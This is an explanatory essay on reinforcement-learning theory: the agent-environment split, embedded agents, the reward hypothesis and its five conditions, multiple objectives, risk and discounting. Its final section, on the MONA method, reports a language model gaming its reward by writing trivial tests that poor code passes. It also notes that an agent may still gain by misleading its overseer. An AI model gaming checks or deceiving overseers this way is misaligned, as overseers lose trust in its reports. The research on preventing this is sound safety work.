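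The formalism doesn't determine which side is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a rule that turns a history into probabilities for the next action, and an environment as a rule that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and vice versa.

Abel and colleagues call the field's neglect of the agent the "environment spotlight", the first of their three dogmas. Most of the standard concepts, such as the transition probabilities and the optimal policy, describe the problem, and the agent is only a way to produce the solution. They don't propose a general model of agents, but they want one so that researchers can study questions such as where an agent ends and its environment begins, and how limited resources affect the agent.

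### An agent inside its world

A real program runs on a physical computer, which can break. Suppose the controller of the factory machine stores the policy "if worn, repair" in a memory chip, and vibration from a worn machine sometimes corrupts the chip. The policy can then change without the agent choosing to change it. An engineer could add the condition of the chip to the state, but the ordinary equation would still assume that the agent can choose any action in every state, even when its policy is corrupted.

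Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the separation between agent and environment in two steps, first putting the agent's code and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment determines which policy it gets. An agent can then predict, for example, that people will update its code. But rewards can now depend on the agent's code, so for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run.

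At this stage a separate and unlimited computer still runs the agent's code. Orseau and Ring then make the environment do this too, so the agent has only as much time and memory as its world provides. In simplified notation, the value is

V(h) = Σ p(x | h) [w u(hx) + V(hx)]

Here h is the record of the agent's contents so far, x is what it contains next, and hx is the record with x added. The function u measures how good that record is, and w is the weight given to this step. Unlike the Bellman equation, this equation has no action and no maximum, and the agent's decisions are part of how the world runs. The only choice left is which program to start with, and Orseau and Ring assign it to the programmers, who are also part of the world.

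In their example, an agent is a patch of a grid whose cells follow fixed local rules, and u is 1 while a certain pattern in the patch, its "heart", survives. The best starting program is the one expected to keep the heart intact longest, perhaps by avoiding moving patterns that would destroy it. The program doesn't need to contain u, just as the operator with the card doesn't need to know the value of a repaired machine. Once the patch starts interacting with its surroundings, the boundary between them may blur or disappear.

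This model is more realistic than the MDP but much less useful for calculation. Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about p, which here stands for the laws of the whole universe. They add that their approach may be a step backward for narrow applications, because it hides the loop of action and observation that engineers work with.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) brought more attention to the problem of an agent that is part of the world it has to understand. Such an agent can't hold a complete model of that world, since the model would have to include the agent and the model itself.

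The standard formalism can still describe some embedded agents. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, also study an agent simulated by its environment. They prove that if the rest of the world affects the agent only through its inputs, the agent faces a POMDP with infinitely many states. An outsider can then describe the agent in the usual way, although its finite memory prevents it from producing some behaviors. The condition excludes the corrupted chip, because there the world changes the policy directly.

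They also prove that an agent pursuing a goal they call interactivity does worse if it stops learning. Interactivity rewards complex behavior that the agent can still learn to predict from experience. In their practical version, the score is zero whenever the predictions stop changing, so the goal itself requires continual learning. The proof is therefore weak evidence that an agent with an ordinary reward would also have to keep learning.

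### Predicting oneself

Embedding matters most when the world contains other agents that resemble the decision maker. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. It has beliefs about whole "universes" that include itself, rather than about a separate environment, so its own choices are evidence about which universe it is in.

Suppose two copies of a program each choose whether to cooperate, without communicating. Each gets a reward of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its copy as a fixed part of the environment will defect, because defecting earns a higher reward whatever the copy does. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. It doesn't need to be certain of a match, because cooperating has the higher expected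 reward if the chance of a match is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the world, which here is cooperating. Causal decision theory considers only what an action brings about, and one program's choice doesn't cause the other's. An ordinary MDP avoids the dispute because the choice comes from outside the model, so p(s′ | s, a) can be read both as the effect of an action and as the evidence it provides. For an agent inside its world these can differ, and the modeler has to decide which to use. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential reading, partly because it permits cooperation and partly because current AI sequence models estimate probabilities of this kind.

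Their agents don't need a Markovian or stationary world, but they must give the true universe some probability from the start. This is hard when agents predict each other. If the second agent hasn't considered the first agent's actual policy, adding it to the possibilities changes the second agent's predictions and may change its best policy. The first agent may not have considered that new policy, and adding it can change the first agent's best policy in turn.

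Meulemans and colleagues prove that there are predictors that cover all computable universes as well as agents that use the same predictor. The agents in the proof are idealized, and no real computer could carry out their calculations exactly. An agent must also give every action it might take a nonzero probability. If it were certain that it would cooperate, calculating what to expect after defecting would mean dividing by zero.

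## Can every goal be written as a reward?

People can judge an agent by adding up its rewards even if it sees only part of the state, faces changing rules or runs on a computer inside its own environment. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the broader claim that all goals can be "well thought of" as maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward that the agent receives over time.

The hypothesis is plausible because a reward only has to measure success, not describe how to achieve it. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that people can supply the reward themselves, for example by clicking a thumbs-up, when they can recognize what they want but can't define it. A designer can also make any policy with one fixed action per state the best one, by giving a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other.

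Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, accept this last point but think it sets the standard too low. Training on a complex task seldom finds the best policy, so they want a reward that also ranks the other policies correctly. Much of the dispute about the hypothesis comes from people using different standards.

The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) note that if this definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

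### Is reward enough for intelligence?

Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, make a different claim. They suggest that intelligence and all its abilities, such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving to maximize reward. A squirrel that has to avoid hunger needs to recognize good nuts, remember where it put them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness might need to follow a conversation to predict the next mess. Even a reward for collecting round pebbles could lead an agent to learn about tides, drive vehicles or set up a company.

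The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess and shogi. Go researchers had treated openings, shape, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero became good at all of them with a reward that depended only on the result of the game.

This claim and the reward hypothesis could each be true without the other. It might be possible to write every goal as a reward, even if no program could learn to talk from rewards in a reasonable time. And collecting pebbles might require great intelligence even if some other goals can't be written as rewards.

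TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objects that "reward is enough" is too vague to mean much, and that Silver and colleagues repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. AlphaZero is such evidence, but only for board games with an exact score. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) traces the idea to behaviorism and to the economists' model of people as self-interested maximizers. Silver and colleagues say they differ from behaviorists because they allow an agent to build up and use an internal state. Either way, the idea's origins are weak evidence about whether it is true.

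Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a single reward could produce learning, imitation and simple language. But they doubt that it could produce the full range of human language, because people often have conflicting aims when they talk, such as persuading a friend and keeping that friend's trust. Language models have since acquired many of these abilities largely by predicting human text, so reward is not the only way to produce them, though it might still be sufficient.

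### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling and colleagues asked what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. The ranking also covers lotteries, which assign a probability to each of several histories. Their first four conditions are the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used in the 1940s to justify maximizing expected utility.

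Completeness requires a ranking of any two options, though ties are allowed. Someone who likes apples and bananas equally meets this requirement, but someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared does not.

Transitivity requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. This excludes goals with cyclic preferences. For example, three owners voting on repairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one, even if each owner's own ranking is consistent. The goal "do what most owners prefer" can therefore violate transitivity.

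Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third one does not change their ranking. If someone prefers an apple to a banana, they must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate. The Allais paradox is a well-known violation. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of $1 million removed from both options. Independence therefore excludes goals that give certainty extra weight.

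Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. This rules out absolute priorities. Suppose a factory owner wants above all to avoid deaths, and only then to make as many items as possible. Let A be 101 items with no deaths, B be 100 items with no deaths, and C be a death. A lottery between A and C is worse than B if it carries any chance of a death and better than B if it carries none, so no lottery is exactly as good as B.

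A goal that meets these four conditions has a utility function, u, and one lottery is better than another if its expected utility is higher. The change in utility at each step could serve as a reward, but it might depend on everything that has happened so far. A reward in an MDP depends only on the latest step, so Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference.

Let t be a single step, A and B two possible continuations, and t·A the step t followed by A. For every step there must be a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, that makes these two lotteries equally good for any A and B:

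- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A

If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are fair coin tosses between A and B, and they differ only in which continuation has to wait for step t. The condition then means not caring which one waits. If γ(t) is 0.5, the delayed continuation counts for half as much but is twice as likely, so the two lotteries still balance. In terms of utility, the condition is

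u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

Adding the same first step to two continuations can therefore shrink the difference between them but can't reverse their order. Koopmans's stationarity axiom has a similar effect.

Bowling and colleagues' Markov Reward Theorem is that a goal meets all five conditions if and only if there are a utility u, a reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

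for every step t and history h. To derive this from the conditions, give the empty history a utility of 0 and let r(t) be the utility of step t alone. If A is the history h and B is the empty history, the equation before last becomes u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t)u(h), which is the theorem. In the other direction, r(t) is the same for both continuations and cancels out, which leaves the fifth condition. The result has the form of a Bellman equation, except that γ may vary from step to step. In a task that ends, for example, γ is 0 at the last step.

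The theorem leaves the reward hypothesis open, but anyone who defends it now has to argue that every real goal meets the five conditions. Psychologists have found that people's choices violate the first four in many ways. Bowling and colleagues reply that people may have consistent goals and pursue them badly. This reply is less convincing when someone has thought about the Allais paradox and stands by both choices.

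### Whose goal is it?

The "received" signal in Sutton's hypothesis could come from the agent's own observations or from someone else. Bowling and colleagues call goals subjective in the first case and objective in the second. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes the second case using Alice, who has a task in mind and chooses a reward, and Bob, who learns to maximize it.

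The theorem covers both cases, but in the second case the histories are Alice's. Suppose the owner of the machine that wears out can read a wear gauge, while the program controlling the machine sees only the finished items. The owner can base the reward on the gauge, even though the program can't work out that reward from what it sees. The five conditions then apply to the owner's preferences, and the theorem doesn't show that the program has any preferences of its own.

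### A goal that no reward captures

A simple goal can fail the fifth condition. Suppose a cook serves fish or meat at lunch and again at dinner, and a customer wants the two meals to differ. The state is either lunch or dinner, and both come equally often whatever the cook serves. Let L(fish) be the reward for fish at lunch and D(fish) the reward for fish at dinner, with L(meat) and D(meat) defined the same way.

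| Lunch | Dinner | Reward per day | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | Meat | L(fish) + D(meat) | Yes |
| Meat | Fish | L(meat) + D(fish) | Yes |
| Fish | Fish | L(fish) + D(fish) | No |
| Meat | Meat | L(meat) + D(meat) | No |

The rewards of the two acceptable menus add up to L(fish) + L(meat) + D(fish) + D(meat), and so do the rewards of the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable menus earned more than both unacceptable ones, the first total would be larger, but the totals are equal. Any reward that makes both acceptable menus optimal therefore makes the unacceptable ones optimal too. Discounting multiplies both dinner rewards by γ, so the totals are still equal.

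Abel and colleagues used an abstract version of this example to prove that some tasks have no suitable reward. They considered three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories of a fixed length. In the paper's appendix, they add that no choice of transition probabilities or γ would solve the problem.

Google DeepMind (2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way around a grid in either direction. If a reward makes both directions optimal, both moves are equally good in every cell along the way. A robot that keeps turning back would then earn just as much reward without ever getting around the grid.

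A designer could settle for one acceptable menu, giving a reward of 1 for fish at lunch and 1 for meat at dinner. The cook would then serve a varied menu every day. But if the fish arrives too late for lunch and the cook has to serve meat, meat at dinner still earns the reward, even though fish would make the menu varied. The reward makes the right policy optimal, but it leads to the wrong choice when the cook can't follow that policy.

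Sometimes it is enough for a reward to rank every acceptable menu above every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable menus score differently. Suppose the customer objects only to eating meat twice. No reward makes the other three menus equally good and also better than meat twice. But a reward of 1 for each fish dish gives those three menus 2, 1 and 1, and gives meat twice 0.

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each requirement, such as "this policy must beat that one", is therefore a linear inequality, and a computer can solve the whole set or show that it has no solution. In tests on small environments, most with four states and three actions, they chose sets of acceptable policies at random. Under nearly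 every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Tasks that people want may be easier or harder to express as rewards than random ones.

The check requires full knowledge of the environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both, so Alice needs to know which environment Bob will act in.

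Other goals depend on things that never happen. A customer might want a cook who would serve eggs at breakfast, even though the restaurant is never open for breakfast. Two cooks who differ only in this way produce the same histories and so earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by defining goals in terms of histories. Skalse and Abate think some goals of this general kind are useful, such as the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state. This instruction concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does.

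### Adding memory to the state

The cook's problem disappears if the state includes what the cook served at lunch. There are now three states: lunch, dinner after fish and dinner after meat. With a reward of 1 for a dinner that differs from lunch, both varied menus earn 1 a day and both repetitive ones earn 0. Maximizing this reward also leads to the right choice when the fish arrives late.

In the original version, the customer's preferences violate temporal γ-indifference. If meat is at least as good as fish for dinner alone, it must still be at least as good after a lunch of meat, but the customer then wants fish. If fish is better alone, a lunch of fish leads to the same contradiction. Once the state includes lunch, meat after fish and meat after meat are different steps and can have different rewards.

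Defenders of the hypothesis can argue that, by Powell's definition, the state should have included lunch from the start. Abel and colleagues instead take the state as given by the environment and ask what a reward based on it can express. The cook doesn't need to remember lunch to predict which meal comes next, so the customer's goal is the only reason to add lunch to the state.

Including memory in the state can greatly increase the number of states. If a cook knows ten dishes and must not repeat any from the last six meals, there are a million possible records of those meals. Some goals need only a short summary, such as a count or a note that something has happened, but the designer has to know what to record. In the extreme case, the state includes the whole history and never recurs.

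The agent needs the memory as well. If only the customer remembers lunch, serving meat at dinner earns 1 on some days and 0 on others. A Q-learner that observes only "dinner" can't predict which reward it will get, because it faces a partially observable MDP.

### Values that can't be compared

Memory doesn't help with goals that violate completeness. The reward hypothesis is the third of the dogmas that Abel and colleagues criticized in 2024, and one of their main objections is that some values can't be compared. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who observes that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball in some respect, such as length or mass. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure.

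Being unable to rank two options differs from being indifferent between them. If the walk and the breakfast were exactly equal, adding a free coffee to the breakfast would make it the better choice. Someone who still can't rank them after the coffee is added wasn't indifferent.

One reply is that a program has to do something, so its designer must rank the options somehow. That is a good practical reason to choose a ranking, but the designer may not have had one beforehand, in which case the reward expresses a decision that nobody has properly justified. Abel and colleagues don't propose giving up rewards. They say the hypothesis hardly deserves to be called a dogma, since it was useful and Sutton openly offered it as a hypothesis. They want designers to know what the five conditions exclude and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints and logical formulas.

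### Several objectives

Designers often want several things at once. Silver and colleagues say that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weights can't produce every reasonable compromise.

Suppose a self-driving taxi can take one of three routes. The first scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the second scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and the third scores 4 for both. A passenter who judges a route by its worse score will want the third. But if the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the third route always gets 4 and one of the others gets at least 5.

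A designer who wants the lower of two scores to be as high as possible can use that lower score as the reward if the agent makes only one choice. This is harder when the scores build up over many steps, because the best action depends on which total is behind, so the state has to include both totals. Skalse and Abate prove that, without such additions to the state, a goal based on the expected totals of several rewards can be written as one reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of those totals. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out making the lowest total as high as possible, giving one objective strict priority, and maximizing one total while keeping another above a minimum.

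A single reward can fail to express a goal that includes a limit. Suppose a delivery company wants to earn as much as possible while damaging at most one parcel a day on average. Driving fast earns 10 a day and damages two parcels, while driving slowly earns 4 and damages none. The best plan is to drive fast on half the days, which earns 7 a day on average. A single reward has to set a penalty for each damaged parcel. If the penalty is below 3, driving fast every day is best, and if it is above 3, driving slowly every day is best. At exactly 3, both earn 4 after the penalty, so every mixture is equally good, including driving fast every day, which breaks the limit.

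Bowling and colleagues reply that goals with such limits can be inconsistent. Suppose the company tosses a coin each morning and makes deliveries only if it lands heads. Before the toss, a plan to drive fast is acceptable because the expected damage is one parcel. After heads, the expected damage is two, so the same plan exceeds the limit. This reversal violates independence and resembles the broken plans that Strotz described. The company can avoid the reversal by choosing one policy for the whole year and keeping to it, since the days without deliveries also count toward the average.

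Another option is to keep the rewards separate. The cook's customer could count fish dishes with one reward and meat dishes with another, and accept any menu that averages at least one of each per day. Only the two varied menus in the table pass. Miura's *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. The proof does not cover policies that involve chance. For example, a cook who tosses a coin before each meal passes the customer's test, averaging one of each per day, but repeats the dish on half the days.

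Vamplew and colleagues argue that animals have several objectives too. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can often wait, and the brain values food more as hunger rises. Brains may work this way, but that doesn't show that one reward couldn't express the same goals, because an MDP can include hunger in the state and make the reward for food depend on it. Their practical argument is stronger. A program that has learned about safety and speed separately can adapt quickly when its designer changes their importance, while one trained only on a combined number may have to learn again.

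### Risk

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes an average, so it ignores risk. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that reliably earns 5 with one that has a 50 percent chance of earning 11 and otherwise earns nothing. The second has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person might prefer the first.

Economists usually describe caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows. If the utility of a total is its square root, the safe policy has a utility of 2.24 and the risky one an expected utility of 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no reward based only on the state and action can, in general, turn a return into such a utility when γ is at least 0.5. If two rewards rank every history in the same order, their returns can differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor.

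The difficulty is that the same gain has to count for different amounts at different times. Going from 0 to 9 raises the square root by 3, but going from 16 to 25 raises it by only 1, so the reward for earning 9 must depend on the total so far. The owner of Bellman's gold mines who wanted to pay off a debt had to keep track of the gold already mined for the same reason. Silver and colleagues are right that rewards can represent this kind of caution if the state includes the running total (and, with discounting, the number of steps so far).

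Some attitudes to risk also violate independence. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty for variance, the best plan is to choose the number it didn't receive, so that the total is always 1. They point out that a reward can make this plan optimal if the state includes the first number.

But no reward can match the penalty's ranking of all lotteries. If the penalty is three times the variance, a certain 1 ranks above an even chance of 1 or 2. Replacing the result of each option with 10 half the time reverses the order.

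## What does the choice of time horizon do to an agent?

Rewards do not define a goal until someone decides how to add them up over time. In the example of the machine that wears out, the owner earns 10 per step from a good machine and 4 from a worn one, and a repair costs 5. Whether a worn machine is worth repairing depends on how far ahead the owner counts rewards.

### Four ways to add up rewards

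A finite total adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps. Without discounting, repairing a worn machine is worthwhile with three steps left but not with one or two, the same result as with γ = 0.9.

With a discounted sum, the answer depends on γ. A worn machine is worth 4/(1 − γ) to an owner who never repairs it. Solving the Bellman equation for an owner who always does, and subtracting, gives the advantage of repairing:

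(13.2γ − 9) / [(1 − γ)(1 + 0.2γ)]

The denominator is positive for every γ below 1, so repairing is better exactly when 13.2γ is more than 9, which means when γ is above 15/22, or about 0.68.

The long-run average has no discount factor. A repaired machine runs for five steps on average before it wears out, and the repair takes one more, so an average cycle earns 5 × 10 − 5 = 45 over six steps, or 7.5 a step. An owner who never repairs eventually earns 4 a step.

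Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as the average:

| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | Worn machine, never repaired | Worn machine, always repaired | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1.8 | Run |
| 0.65 | 2.9 | 4 | 3.6 | Run |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 4 | 4.2 | Repair |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4 | 6.4 | Repair |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 7.4 | Repair |
| Long-run average | No limit | 4 | 7.5 | Repair |

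Anything that happens only once has no effect on the average. If a new machine comes with a rebate of 100, an owner who forgets to claim it still averages 7.5. Blackwell's 1962 criterion corrects this. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Claiming the rebate raises the discounted sum whatever γ is, so a Blackwell-optimal policy claims it, and such a policy also always has the best possible average.

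Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has a policy of this kind. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) outline a proof in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. The value of any fixed policy is one polynomial in γ divided by another, as in the formula above, so the difference between two such values is either always zero or zero at only finitely many points. Since there are finitely many policies and states to compare, there is a last point below 1 at which any comparison changes, and beyond it the ranking stays the same. For the machine, that point is 15/22.

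Grand-Clément and Petrik also show how to calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough for ordinary discounted methods to find a Blackwell-optimal policy. The calculation requires the MDP's rewards and probabilities, which a learning program usually doesn't have. Guessing is risky because the threshold can be very close to 1. If a repair cost 25, repairing would still have the better average, 4.17 against 4, but it would have the higher discounted sum only with γ above 0.993, so even 0.99 would be too low.

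### What γ does in a learning program

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which engineers call the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 the effective horizon is ten steps, but rewards after the tenth still carry 35 percent of the total weight. The horizon in seconds also depends on how long a step lasts. In Murphy's example, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so a γ of 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. For DQN, the Atari program, the effective horizon was under seven seconds.

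There are economic reasons to discount, but engineers may also lower γ to make learning easier. According to Grand-Clément and Petrik, the discount factor is in some applications only an artificial device for reducing variance or making an algorithm converge. If every reward contains independent random noise of the same size, the variance of the return is about 5 times that of a single reward when γ is 0.9, and 50 times when γ is 0.99. To guarantee that its error falls to a tenth of the initial value, value iteration needs 22 rounds when γ is 0.9 and 230 when γ is 0.99.

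A high γ also increases the values far more than the gap between them. With γ = 0.9, repairing the worn machine is worth 64.4 and running it once more is worth 62.0. With γ = 0.999, the figures are about 7,490 and 7,486, so an error of a tenth of a percent could lead to the wrong choice. The values are also sensitive to γ. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant stream of rewards by more than 10 percent.

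If an engineer chose a discount factor of γ = 0.6 to speed up training, a controller could learn every value exactly and still leave the machine worn, earning 4 per step instead of 7.5.

### When γ makes no difference

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting is the wrong objective for continuing tasks, which never end or restart. Its central result, which also appears in co-author Sutton's textbook with Barto, is that γ has no effect on which policy is best if a policy's value is averaged over the states it visits.

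Let d(s) be the fraction of time a policy spends in state s over the long run, and g its average reward per step. Suppose the starting state is drawn at random with probabilities d(s). The next state then has the same probabilities, and so does every later one. The expected reward is therefore g at every step, and

Σ d(s) V(s) = g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1 − γ)

For a given γ, every policy's average reward is divided by the same number, so the policy with the highest average reward always ranks first.

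We can check this with the machine example. An owner who always repairs has a good machine five sixths of the time. With γ = 0.9, the average value is 5/6 × 77.1 + 1/6 × 64.4 = 75, which equals the average reward per step, 7.5, divided by 1 − γ, or 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the average value is 15, compared with 8 for an owner who never repairs.

This is consistent with the earlier table, in which an owner with γ = 0.5 should leave a worn machine alone, because the two calculations measure different things. The table compares the two policies starting from a worn machine, when the owner has to pay for the repair first. The average includes all the time the repair policy spends with a good machine, while under the other policy the machine is always worn.

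Q-learning makes the first kind of comparison, choosing the action with the highest estimated value in the present state, so γ still affects its choices. Naik and colleagues describe a program that can take a reward of 1 immediately or 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the same choice, waiting earns twice as much on average. But a Q-learner will wait only if 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, that is, if γ is above about 0.84.

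The result also depends on the task continuing forever and on the long-run fractions being the same wherever the program starts. If a factory really has a 10 percent chance of closing after each step, the owner's present state matters and γ is part of the problem's definition. If one mistake can break a machine for good, the starting state and early choices have permanent effects.

Naik and colleagues' other objection concerns programs that use a function approximator instead of a table. With a table, some policy is best in every state. A function approximator may be too small to represent that policy, and of the policies it can represent, one may be better in some states and another in others. Suppose a shop's program can't tell morning from evening, so it has to follow one rule all day. Rule A earns 3 every morning and nothing in the evening, while rule B earns 2 every evening and nothing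 in the morning.

| Rule | Value in the morning (γ = 0.5) | Value in the evening (γ = 0.5) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

Neither rule is better at both times, so the discounted values don't settle which to use. A designer could choose between them by weighting the two states. Naik and colleagues reply that weighting the states by how often they occur brings back the average reward, and that favoring the starting state makes little sense in a task that may never return to it. Their argument is good when the task has no natural end and nobody has a separate reason to discount.

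### Learning the average directly

A program can learn Howard's gain and relative values from experience by keeping an estimate of the average reward and subtracting it from each reward it receives. For the machine, the average is 7.5, and a good machine is worth 12.5 more than a worn one. Repairing a worn machine then scores −5 − 7.5 + 12.5 = 0, while running it scores 4 − 7.5 = −3.5. The gap is about the same as with γ = 0.999, but the two numbers the program compares are no longer in the thousands.

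According to Naik and colleagues, Schwartz proposed the first reinforcement-learning method of this type in 1993, and a version of Q-learning with a convergence guarantee followed in 2001. One difficulty with the approach is that a slight change in a policy can completely change its average. Suppose a machine earns 10 per step until it breaks, and a careless operator has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it at each step. The machine will eventually break, so the careless operator's long-run average is 0, while that of a careful operator who never breaks it is 10. With discounting at γ = 0.99, the careless policy is worth 999.9 and the careful one 1,000. An agent that maximizes the average would therefore give up almost any short-term gain to avoid the risk, while a discounting agent would give up very little.

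Recent work has extended average-reward methods to harder cases. In a multichain MDP, a policy can lead to separate groups of states that it never leaves, so its average reward may depend on where it starts. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) presents what it calls the first essentially model-free algorithms for the general case that don't convert the problem into a discounted one. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues, 2026) considers actions that take different lengths of time, as Howard's taxi trips would. It proposes a different kind of average because existing methods divide rewards by durations, which can give the wrong rate if either changes over time. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts methods that learn a probability distribution,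 rather than a single expected value, to the average-reward setting.

### Discounts that vary, and the end of an episode

Another option is to let γ depend on the transition, as White (2016) does in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*. An episode, such as one game of backgammon, then ends with a transition whose γ is 0. The next game can begin at once, but its rewards don't count toward the previous one.

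Bowling and colleagues also let γ vary, so that one definition covers these criteria. Keeping γ at 1 gives a total or average reward, and keeping it at a constant below 1 gives a discounted sum. They prefer one policy to another if, from some step on, its expected total is always at least as high. Without discounting, an owner who starts with a worn machine and always repairs is behind for two steps, level after three, and ahead from then on.

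White's experiments with a simulated taxi show how much it matters where the cut-off is placed. The taxi must pick up and deliver a passenger. Each step carries a penalty of 1, except a successful pickup or delivery. Turning adds a further penalty, which is larger with a passenger on board.

- With γ = 0.1 at the moment of pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, the taxi found the best route, with a total reward of −7.7.
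- With γ = 0 at the moment of pickup, it ignored which way it would be facing afterward and had to make more turns. Its total was −8.
- With γ = 0 whenever it was at the pickup point with the passenger on board, it never made the delivery. Driving away and coming back cost only 2.6 before the cut-off applied again, which was less than the cost of the journey.

The sign of the rewards affects whether an agent gains from reaching the end. If every step brings a negative reward, the agent does better by ending early. Suppose instead that every step brings a reward of 1 and the agent can end the episode for a final reward of 5. It should do so only when the discount factor γ is below 0.8, because continuing indefinitely is worth 1/(1 − γ). Arguments about power-seeking AI involve similar comparisons.

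Pitis asked whether a consistent agent needs a constant γ. In his example, someone walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. The walker can jump down to a lower path but not climb back. Pitis assigned utilities to seven possible routes. With γ = 0.9, rewards that fit the utilities of five routes give the other two routes −30 and −20 instead of 100 and 0, which reverses their order. No other constant γ below 1 works. But the utilities satisfy all seven of his axioms for rational choice, which include consistent planning and a requirement that the distant future eventually matters less. The axioms lead to a Bellman equation in which the discount depends on the state and action, and may exceed 1 for some steps.

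A constant γ can still produce the right behavior if the designer changes the rewards. Pitis proves that for any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one set of rewards gives the correct best policy and action values for that policy. With γ = 0, each reward has to be the whole value of the action, so the owner's controller would receive 64.4 for repairing a worn machine and 62.0 for running it. It would then repair the machine without looking ahead, because the rewards already include the value of what happens later. Worse policies may still be ranked in the wrong order, which matters if training never finds the best one.

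### Training an agent to look one step ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea as a safety measure against reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. In multi-step reward hacking, an early action makes a later reward easier to get, and an overseer who checks each step separately may see nothing wrong.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training counts only the reward for the present step, as if γ were 0. An overseer adds to that reward an approval score for how useful the action seems likely to be later. In the machine example, a perfect overseer would add 69.4 to the reward of −5 for repairing and 58.0 to the reward of 4 for running. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing its consequences.

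Farquhar and colleagues prove that, in a simple causal model, ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while MONA gives it an incentive to influence only those of the present step. The overseer's approval is part of the present step, so the agent may still gain by misleading the overseer.

They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had kept back. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. (The researchers had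 told the model to begin as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

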